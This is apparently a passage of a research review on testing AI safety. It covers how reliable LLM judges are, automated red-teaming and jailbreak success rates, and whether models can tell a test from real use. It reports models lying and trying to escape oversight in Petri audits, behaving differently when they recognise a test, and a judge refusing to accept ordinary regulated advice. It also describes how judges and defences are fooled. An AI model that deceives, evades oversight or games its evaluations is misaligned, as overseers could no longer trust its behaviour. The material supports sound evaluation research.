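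To test the effect of length and layout, the experimenter rewrites a reply without changing its content. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source tool from RAND that automates this. One model lengthens, shortens, paraphrases or reformats each reply, a second model checks the result, and a person can correct it. They tested four judges on HarmBench, FORTRESS (a benchmark of misuse that threatens national security or public safety) and PERSUADE (a set of school essays scored from 1 to 6). The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

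| Change to the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact duplicates) | 83 | 68 | 38 |
| Layout only, three versions | 73–83 | 50–62 | 35–53 |
| Paraphrase | 58 | 72 | 60 |
| Longer | 65 | 77 | 43 |
| Shorter | 73 | not reported | 48 |

Dev, Sloan and colleagues concluded that layout changes reduce judges' accuracy more than paraphrasing does. The HarmBench results support this, but the FORTRESS results show the reverse. Judges' scores on the essays are low in every row, including the one for unchanged text, so they mostly reflect how hard it is to match the exact level on a six-point scale. Extra length made no consistent difference. Each benchmark has only about ten original items, so one or two verdicts can move a judge's score by ten points or more. The harness is therefore better for finding judges that need further checking than for ranking the causes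 of error. It doesn't fix the problems it finds, so the remedy is to choose a different judge, prompt or rubric before the real test.

Same-family preference is harder to isolate, because the answers a judge favours from its own family may simply be better. Testing for it requires several models that both write and grade, plus human labels, to show whether each judge scores its own family higher than people and other judges do. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), a study from the human resources software company Workday, had four models write documents and each grade the work of all four. But it had no human verdicts on those documents, and it averaged the results over all pairs of writer and judge because it was testing whether judges repeat their own verdicts.

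### The same verdict for different reasons

In Shergadwala's study, four models wrote performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees. Each judge then graded all 320 documents 90 times, for a total of 115,200 gradings. Some instructions were objective, such as a word limit or the use of a required phrase, and others were subjective, such as a motivational tone. On average, repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time for both kinds of instruction, with slightly higher agreement for the subjective ones.

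The reasons varied much more. For each verdict, software extracted the number, quotation or claim that the justification relied on, then grouped the ones that matched. The most common reason appeared in only 19% of runs for a check on a 200-word limit, because the judge kept giving different word counts, but in 99% for a check on whether a review used a required phrase. For subjective checks, the figure ranged from 35%, for whether a statement sounded "action-oriented", to 83%, for whether its headline was a punchy slogan. The reasons were therefore most consistent when the judge could quote specific text as evidence, or when a general impression was enough.

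A judge can give different reasons on different runs without making a mistake. A career statement may contain several energetic verbs, and the judge may cite "transform" on one run and "lead" on the next. Two different word counts can't both be right, but the error doesn't affect the verdict if the document is far below the limit. It matters when the document is close to the limit, at 198 words for example, or when somebody relies on the rationale as an audit record. The 99% figure also doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge that always answers "yes" would be perfectly consistent.

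Shergadwala, like IMDA, recommends using ordinary code for rules that can be checked by counting or exact matching, but the study didn't test combining code with a model judge. Another check is whether the judge's reasoning supports its verdict. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, Dev, Sloan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote reasoning that conflicted with the score it returned, and they replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't.

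### Disagreement over what counts as safe

A judge that gives consistent verdicts may still disagree with other judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, compared six judges on the same 356 questions and replies. In 300 of them, the user wanted advice or a decision in a regulated area such as finance, immigration or hiring. The other 56 concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about every reply. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the English versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

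| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

On the safety of regulated advice, the judges agreed no more than chance would predict, although their raw agreement was 74%. One cause was that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly accepted them. The disagreement seems to be more about policy than about misreading the text. Judges had to rate whether a reply was safe, but the rubric didn't specify whether a chatbot may, for example, estimate someone's credit score.

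Results also varied by language when the researchers machine-translated everything into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. On violence, alpha for safety was 0.61 in French but 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. On regulated advice, alpha stayed close to zero in every language. The published French and Farsi results for regulated advice are identical on all six criteria, so one set is probably a copying error. In one case, the Gemini 2.5 Flash judge called a Hindi reply unsafe because it lacked a warning, yet passed the English original, which also lacked one. The researchers noticed that this judge was generally better at recognising what was present than what was missing. The same weakness worried Clegg and colleagues in the anaesthesia example.

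In the study, a model also rewrote each regulated-advice reply in ten styles, including formal, chatty, cautious and enthusiastic. The judges changed some of their verdicts, but the test can't show that these changes were errors, because a cautious version of a loan recommendation may really be safer than an enthusiastic one. The whole study has no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency, not their accuracy.

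Vishnubhotla and colleagues doubt that panels of LLM judges help when members use different definitions of safety. Dev, Sloan and colleagues found no gain from panels in a small test, for which they edited 32 records of an AI agent at work so that half broke the rubric and half satisfied it. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four of the 16 acceptable records. The best panel of three judged 29 of the 32 records correctly, as many as each of the best single judges, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick.

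### Conversations from real users

Benchmark replies are usually tidier than private chatbot conversations. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) used 2,123 conversations with Replika, an app that plays the user's friend or partner, taken from screenshots users had posted on Reddit. Twenty judges sorted each conversation into one of eight kinds of harm or "no harm". GPT-4o was the most accurate at 86%, and Llama 3 8B was the least accurate at 26%. A judge that always chose the sexual behaviour category would have scored about 48%, because that was the category's share of the conversations.

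Manipulation was the hardest category. Judges were right at most 75% of the time when they applied that label, whereas the best judges reached 98% for sexual behaviour and 99% for substance abuse. A chatbot that uses a lonely person's affection to keep them online may never write an objectionable sentence, while an insult or a drug reference is visible in a single line.

False alarm rates varied widely. Of the 465 harmless conversations, Mistral Medium 3 flagged 417, or 90%, while a small Qwen3 model flagged 3%. Some judges labelled a role-play about escaping from kidnappers as physical aggression. These rates would probably be lower in daily use, because the harmless conversations in the benchmark had already misled several models. Ren and colleagues had six models screen almost 44,000 conversations, and people reviewed only those that at least four of the six had flagged. This process also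 excluded harmful conversations that the screening models missed, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how many of those a judge would catch.

The labels may also make the judges look better than they are. The annotator's first labels agreed only moderately with the models' most common answer (a kappa of 0.59), and the annotator then revised them while looking at the models' answers. Blind labelling by two or more people would have avoided this. The only remedy the study tested, having the judges reason more before giving a verdict, didn't consistently improve accuracy.

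### Financial promotions and manipulated text

Regulators often write principles that have no checklist. An advertisement, for example, can carry every required disclaimer and still mislead. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested judges on two principles from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The first requires financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the second, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The test used 168 invented promotions for cryptoassets: 100 ordinary ones, 30 reworded, 28 manipulated to obtain the wrong verdict, and 10 borderline.

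The main judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On ordinary promotions, it was right 96% of the time about the "fair, clear and not misleading" principle and 74% of the time about the Consumer Duty. It also handled rewording well. On manipulated promotions, its accuracy was still 92% for the first principle but fell to 27% for the Consumer Duty. These promotions contained reassuring statements that did nothing to fix the underlying problem, and the judge gave the statements too much weight. The 27% is based on only about fifteen promotions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

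Sarkar compared the judge with simpler methods. Programs that only measured how closely a promotion resembled example sentences did better than the judge on the manipulated Consumer Duty cases, at up to 67%, because they gave the inserted statements little weight. On ordinary promotions, they did no better than chance. Another design ran a simple keyword check first and called the judge only when that check was uncertain. It came close to the judge's accuracy on ordinary text, but it got every promotion manipulated to appear fair and clear wrong, because the keyword check gave wrong answers with high confidence and so never triggered the judge.

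The study also measured calibration, which is whether a judge that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. The average gap between the judge's stated probabilities and the actual results was 0.22 to 0.27. Sarkar then used Platt scaling, which fits a curve to convert raw scores into more realistic probabilities. Fitting the curve on 20 promotions cut the gap to between 0.04 and 0.10 on the remaining ordinary promotions. The method needs few examples and is effective against overconfidence, but it doesn't correct for manipulation, because promotions with the same raw score always get the same new score. Manipulated text that earns a high raw score therefore still scores high after the conversion.

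Sarkar argues that even with realistic probabilities, a regulator needs more than a judge's written rationale, because nobody can verify that the rationale produced the verdict. Sarkar proposes adding an auditable layer that scores a promotion by its similarity to approved and disapproved examples. Because the score is a fixed formula, anyone can remove an example and recalculate to see exactly how much it contributed, and a firm could then challenge a particular example. However, the similarity scores were no better than chance on ordinary promotions, so being able to trace them exactly doesn't make them reliable. If the layer were attached to an LLM judge, people could trace the layer's score but still couldn't see how the judge reached its verdict.

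A further weakness of the benchmark is that the same gpt-oss model wrote the promotions and judged them, and Sarkar alone set the labels. To check for a family effect, Sarkar added a second judge, Kimi K2.6, from a different developer. On the manipulated Consumer Duty cases, the kappa between the two judges was only 0.16, which Sarkar takes as proof that the fault lies in the model and not in the promotions. The low agreement does show that the judges graded the same manipulated text differently. But they had agreed only moderately on ordinary Consumer Duty cases (kappa 0.49), and disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right or whether either favours its own family's writing.

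### Whether stronger models judge better

Larger models usually did better in these experiments, but there were many exceptions. Accuracy on the Replika conversations rose from 53% to 76% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, but only from 78% to 79% in the Mistral family. GPT-4o beat the much newer GPT-5.4 by three points. In the harness tests, Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on HarmBench and FORTRESS and nearly matched the best model on the essays. It cost about a twentieth as much per point of accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4.5. So a tester can't choose a judge by its price or general ability.

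*TASTE* provides the clearest evidence because it tests recent models on a task that experts find hard. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

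With 92 pairs, a score between about 40% and 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 scored only just above that range, and all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI, scored within it.

Judging a research proposal is a different task from spotting a policy breach. If a benefits chatbot reveals a claimant's address, the rule is written down, the offending words are on the page, and two careful readers will nearly always agree. The value of a proposal depends on results that don't exist yet, on what other groups are doing and on whether the experiment would work. The researchers in *TASTE* began with almost no agreement, matching colleagues' preferences 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't help, and the figure afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, and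 was higher still when the gap between scores was large. *TASTE* therefore measures how well a model predicts experts' clearer preferences, and a poor score doesn't mean that the model will miss a policy breach such as a leaked address.

Baig and colleagues tried several ways to raise the scores:

- More reasoning took Fable 5 from 48% to 60%, but it was the only model that improved both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time.
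- Examples of researchers' past preferences helped some models and not others. The models' explanations suggested that they often picked up shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.
- Each proposal answered a question, and models gave too much weight to how directly it did so, although the rubric told them not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but on only 18 pairs, where that is about three more correct answers.

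A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance, because the researchers had roughly ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. More time and better tools might raise both scores. The objection has some force as a point about the models' best performance, but a tester who runs thousands of cheap gradings will also give the judge little time and no web access.

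### Evidence that never reaches the judge

A judge can fail because the software that prepares its input leaves something out. This is a particular risk with AI agents, which act through tool calls (structured commands that look up a record or change a booking, for example). An agent may issue a call without writing a message, and if the software copies only the messages, the judge's input will be blank where the call should appear.

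Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, found this fault in a working test system. They took 30 recorded agent runs and picked one wrong step and one correct step from each. The original software had removed every tool call, and 53 of the 60 steps appeared blank. They then restored the calls and ran five judges on both versions. The table covers tests in which the record ended at the step being judged. It counts the steps that each judge flagged as wrong in both of two attempts, and the last column gives Youden's *J* calculated from those counts.

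| Judge | Wrong steps flagged, of 30: calls missing → restored | Correct steps flagged, of 30: calls missing → restored | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 → 20 | 0 → 2 | 0.07 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 19 | 15 → 9 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 → 20 | 23 → 7 | −0.03 → 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 0.03 → 0.40 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 → 19 | 17 → 7 | 0.13 → 0.40 |

Restoring the calls improved every judge. Without them, Claude Opus 5 declined to decide on all 26 blank wrong steps, which could have alerted a tester. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of those 26, but it also flagged 22 of the 27 blank correct steps, so someone who looked only at the wrong steps would have thought it was working. None of the answers identified the missing calls. Prompts and settings differed along with the models, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

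The missing calls could also have led to a false finding that hindsight greatly improved Opus 5's judgment. Without the calls, Opus 5 flagged 15 more wrong steps and only two more correct ones when it also saw the rest of each run. With the calls restored, seeing the rest led it to flag only two more wrong steps and no more correct ones. Most of the apparent benefit had come from later text that made up for the missing calls.

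The system's own safeguards missed all this. The system compared each file's digital fingerprint with a stored one, but a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was recorded, and these files were incomplete from the start. Two separately written checking programs also passed them. Xia and colleagues added three controls: stopping when any step fails, rechecking the files just before the judge reads them, and matching every tool result to a call. They tested the controls on 19 faults they introduced deliberately, with a simple recording program in place of the judge. The controls stopped 18, and the remaining fault was an old script that never ran. The test covers only one system and mostly faults the researchers devised themselves, and they acknowledge that the controls would still miss a file changed before its first exact fingerprint was taken.

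Other systems shorten the record on purpose. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of simulated customer-service tasks, the judge received only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and the software cut the middle out of any conversation longer than 12,000 characters. The judge graded each case twice, and a split decision counted as a pass. The study's main finding was that judges passed too many failures. Split decisions affected only about 2% of cases, so they can explain little of this, but the omitted text may have contained some of the evidence of failure.

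A judge can also have the full text of a reply but lack its context. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined agents that handle customers' transactions. The judge scored only the last reply in each turn, so it couldn't detect that an item the customer hadn't asked for had appeared in the shopping cart three turns earlier. The judge wrote 125 notes about possible faults, but the software that decided pass or fail didn't use them and failed none of the 220 rounds. People who read entire transcripts found all the most serious faults of this kind. The study recommends using such a judge only as a cheap check for known faults, and reporting its sensitivity alongside any score.

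Some facts aren't in the transcript. If a benefits agent writes "I've updated your address", only the database can show whether it did. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore proposes judges that can query the database, open files or look up documents before they decide. This gives a judge access to the missing evidence, but its own tool calls can also fail, and someone has to check them.

*MTVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, reports that when one judge received all the evidence, a fluent conversation began to influence its verdict on whether the agent had used its tools correctly. The benchmark now uses code to check the tool calls, one judge to assess whether the agent did what the caller needed, and another to rate the conversation from the transcript alone. The first judge must cite a specific message or tool event for each verdict and can't alter the code's record of what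 the agent did.

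## What automated attacks find and what a success rate means

The result of an automated attack depends on the search as well as on the target and the judge. A chatbot that withstands one search may fail under another, and two testers can correctly calculate very different success rates for the same chatbot.

### How the software searches

Automated red-teaming tools fall into four broad families, which testers often combine.

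| Family | How it works | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt library | Software sends a stored list of harmful requests | Known weaknesses, tested the same way each time | Attacks adapted to the target |
| Adaptive attacker model | A model rewrites a request after seeing the reply and its score | Weaknesses of one particular target and its filters | Goals the tester didn't set, and tactics the model doesn't try |
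| Multi-turn simulation | A model plays a user through a whole conversation | Safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on | Failures that need real tools or real users |
| Auditing agent | A model builds a scenario, plays the user and simulates tools | Misconduct nobody asked for, such as lying about finished work | Scenarios outside its instructions, and behaviour that changes when a test looks artificial |

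Srivastava and colleagues describe two large libraries, JailBench and CySecBench. Software expanded JailBench from 540 harmful requests in Chinese to 10,800, and CySecBench has 12,662 requests about cyberattacks. But developers can tune a model to pass a known list without making it safer in general. Srivastava and colleagues also point out that most safeguards work best in English, so an English library gives the agency little evidence about how well the benefits chatbot's safeguards work when claimants write in Polish.

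Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a weak defence look strong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer forbids, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke most of them more than 90% of the time. For two of the defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers used ample computing power and picked the attack most likely to work, so these rates show that the defences can be broken but don't measure how often ordinary users would break them.

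Longer conversations have a similar effect. In the studies that Srivastava and colleagues reviewed, attacks that tools refined over several turns succeeded much more often than single-message attacks.

Auditing agents search for a wider range of behaviour. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario to test. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript for deception and other behaviour. The first run covered 14 models and 111 seeds and drew out lying, attempts to escape oversight and help with misuse. Anthropic has used Petri on all its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to a non-profit, Meridian Labs, so that people outside the company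 will see the results as neutral.

Petri scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every target, and three judges scored each transcript. The average score depends on the proportion of seeds that give the target a chance to misbehave. Anthropic calls that proportion "largely arbitrary", so the score doesn't estimate how often a model misbehaves in use.

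Results also depend on the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) introduced a rival to Petri with a specially trained auditor that works through real coding agents instead of simulated tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a harm-and-risk score of 13.0 under Petri and 82.1 under ANCHOR. Giving Petri a stronger auditor model and ANCHOR's tasks didn't close the gap. The target still refused 82.6% of the time, compared with 0% under ANCHOR. ANCHOR's developers ran this comparison, but a gap that large means a low score can easily reflect a weak auditor.

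The wording of the auditor's instructions also affects the success rate. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 attacks on five open models, varying the instructions while keeping the attacker model and attack method constant. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target did (1.31). More detailed instructions sometimes lowered the success rate. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks on physical safety succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named the harm broadly and about 5% when they were more specific, apparently because the specific requests triggered refusals.

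Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. This difference is less certain because the templates with examples also differed in other ways, and a single judge scored all the attacks. Still, a red-teaming exercise can't show that a system is free of harms that nobody told the attacker model to look for.

### What the percentage counts

Suppose the contractor reports that attacks on the benefits chatbot have a success rate of 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − 0.99ᴷ. That is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and about 63% for a hundred. The contractor can truthfully report any of these figures for the same chatbot.

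The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard. If attacks always succeed on one goal in a hundred and never on the others, the average success rate is 1% per attempt, but a hundred attempts at each goal will still achieve only 1% of the goals. The average success rate per attempt therefore isn't enough to predict what a persistent attacker can do.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons often ignore the number of attempts. In one, a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new attack was allowed 392 replies per request and needed only one to succeed, while the established attack was allowed one. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per reply succeeds at least once 98% of the time. The researchers also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each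 at a high randomness setting. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, so much of that method's success may have come from repetition. The two figures come from different judges, so the comparison is approximate.

The scoring rule can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gave each reply a risk score. A Qwen3 judge used a rubric covering refusal and how specific and convincing the reply was. The table shows the share of requests each method counted as successful.

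| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful attack under the first two methods and the least successful under the third. The researchers read one model's 50 final replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The study had no independent human labels, so it can't show which method was most accurate overall.

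Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many attempts each was allowed. On one target, an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 replies, compared with 32% for fictional framing with only one. When both could draw up to five replies, fictional framing succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five lines of search to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

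A single audit conversation can contain more than one attempt to make the target model fail. In the Petri audits for *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the transcript, so a longer conversation gave the target more chances to fail but still counted as one audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so any blind spot it had could affect both the search and the score. According to the tool's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, testers can choose the models, the maximum number of turns and whether to filter out unrealistic messages, and each choice changes the test.

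The requests used as attack goals may be poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, for which the reported success rates with no attack ranged from 31% to 52%, depending on the model. Some were harmless, such as a question about how adult-content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited, so a model that answers the other nine may be behaving properly.

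Judges' errors can also vary by target, as Fiedler found with exam questions. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often labeled one of Claude 2.1's safe styles of reply as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Attacks also differ in the access they need. Some require the target's internal parameters or the probabilities it assigns to each word, and others require only its replies. A claimant sees only the replies, but anyone can download an open model and inspect its parameters.

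Anyone reporting a success rate therefore needs to state the goals, the number of attempts and when they stopped, the scoring rule, and the attacker's access. For the benefits chatbot, a usable result might be "an attacker model that saw only the chatbot's replies had 20 attempts at each of 200 goals written by caseworkers, and people confirmed unlawful advice on 14 goals". The agency could compare that with the next version's result if the contractor kept the same conditions.

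### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose a search makes 10,000 attempts and 1% of them succeed. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 catches 90 of the 100 successful attempts. If its specificity is 0.98, it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 unsuccessful ones, or 198. Of the 288 flagged attempts, 31% are real successes, but the tester reports a success rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

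In ordinary grading, the tester could correct the total with the formula for sensitivity and specificity. An adaptive search makes this harder because it builds on every high-scoring reply, including those the judge has misread, and so tends to produce more like them. The judge's specificity on those replies may be far below the 0.98 that the tester measured on ordinary ones.

The more times an attack is tried, the more likely the judge is to record a false success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge has a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly record a success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 tries at each, even if the target never fails. They advise testers to validate the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best of many replies, because a judge that is accurate on single replies may not be accurate after that selection.

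False alarms can outnumber real findings. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) examined an automated search for attacks on AI agents. One version reported 26 findings, of which five were real attacks. Two other versions combined several simpler agents. One reported seven findings, of which three were real attacks, and the other reported 16, of which two were real. These numbers are too small to rank the versions, but they show why a raw count of findings is poor evidence of how many real attacks a search has found.

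Testers can reduce the problem by using one judge to guide the search and another to count the results, though the two may share weaknesses. Human checks are safer. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring system.

People should also read a sample of the unflagged replies. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study in which modest changes to output style raised a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. In extreme cases, deliberate manipulation made a judge pass every harmful reply. A defence that changes how the target writes could therefore lower the measured success rate without preventing any harm.

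### People compared with software

The largest comparison of automated and manual attacks favours automation, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people try to defeat protected AI systems. Users typically had to extract a secret, which the site could verify without an LLM judge. They succeeded in 69.5% of the challenges where they used automation and 47.6% of those they attempted by hand. The success rate also depends heavily on the unit counted. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried.

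Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged eight, partly because the researchers started by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Somebody who gave up after three tries therefore counted as a manual failure. Users also chose when to write a script, and probably did so when they were skilled or determined. Successful manual sessions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but people had no reason to automate easy challenges. A fairer experiment would assign people to each method at random and give them equal time.

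More than 500 people took part in an online competition run by Nasr and colleagues. Together, the participants broke every scenario, while fixed attacks broke none. This is strong evidence against relying on a prompt library alone. It doesn't show that one human tester is better than one adaptive search, because hundreds of people had a chance to find a single weakness.

People and software also find different things. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss unnatural strings of text that software with access to a model's internals can find. People have invented tactics that automated tools don't naturally produce, including some that rely on a long conversation. These tactics often work on many models. An assessor who wants broad coverage has good reason to use both, and to let software try many variations on people's ideas.

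Software can produce thousands of successful attacks that all exploit one fault, as Perez and colleagues found when most of their attacker model's questions contained the word "invisible". In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier methods usually achieved either variety or a high success rate, but not both. At OpenAI, they had one model generate many different goals, then trained an attacker model with rewards for succeeding and for differing from its past attempts. The resulting attacks were considerably more varied and still worked. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the spread of attacks along with the success rate, which would help testers notice when a search has narrowed to one trick.

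There is less evidence about severity. Mulla and colleagues counted successes without weighing the harm each would do, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their success rate combines harms of different severity. For the agency, one reply that makes a claimant miss an appeal deadline matters more than twenty rude ones. A count of successes can't show whether people or software are better at finding the failures that matter most.

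Stronger models are better at both attacking and resisting attacks. Feffer and colleagues repeated their experiment with an unnamed leading commercial model. It broke the open models more often than the original attacker had, and when it was the target, it failed less often than the open models did. The instructions had similar effects in both cases, so those effects don't seem to be specific to weak models. If a tester keeps using an old attacker model while the target improves, falling success rates may overstate how safe the target has become.

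### Why a failed search is weak evidence

The rule of three doesn't apply to an adaptive search, because the inputs aren't a random sample of what users will ask. The search may make 10,000 attempts at disguising requests for help with fraud and never try the ordinary question about an adult son that the chatbot gets wrong. If it finds no failures, the tester learns only that this search found none with this budget. As Kaur argued, the value of that result depends on how often the same search succeeds against systems known to be unsafe.

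The target may also recognise the test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can tell tests from real use. It asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

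These scores measure an ability the models showed when asked, which they may not use unprompted. Li and colleagues assumed that the models answered honestly, and their real transcripts came from public sources that may not resemble a company's private traffic. Internal measurements give some evidence of unprompted recognition. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a report that found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of the real Claude conversations that users had agreed to share.

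Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to state that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave, which suggests that recognition had been making it look safer. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the size and direction of the effect differed between models. A model might behave worse if it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

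*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested. This weakens the case for treating every such statement as proof that a test is invalid. Recognising a test could still change behaviour, because a model may recognise one without saying so. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator judged that the results could no longer support a general claim about the model's behaviour.

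Testers have tried to make audits more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Together, these changes cut signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But the new scenarios hid the opportunities for misconduct among routine material, and as a side effect, some targets never noticed them. Fewer recorded incidents of unrequested action could therefore mean that the target behaved better or that it overlooked the opportunities.

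Real materials also make audits more realistic. Anthropic gave the auditor real system instructions, tools and code, then showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. In scenarios that tempted the target to cheat on a coding task, the judge picked the audit as the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. A perfect imitation would be picked about 50% of the time. The method was less successful for high-stakes scenarios. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts each audit from a transcript of a real coding session, so the auditor doesn't have to invent the opening, but such transcripts may not exist for a rare emergency or a new product.

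### What automated search does well

Automated red-teaming can be worth doing even if its success rate has no clear meaning. Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their criticism to exercises that aim to find examples of bad behaviour rather than measure how often it occurs. One confirmed reply advising a claimant to hide income proves that the chatbot can give such advice, however many attempts it took. Staff can then look for the cause, fix it and check for related faults.

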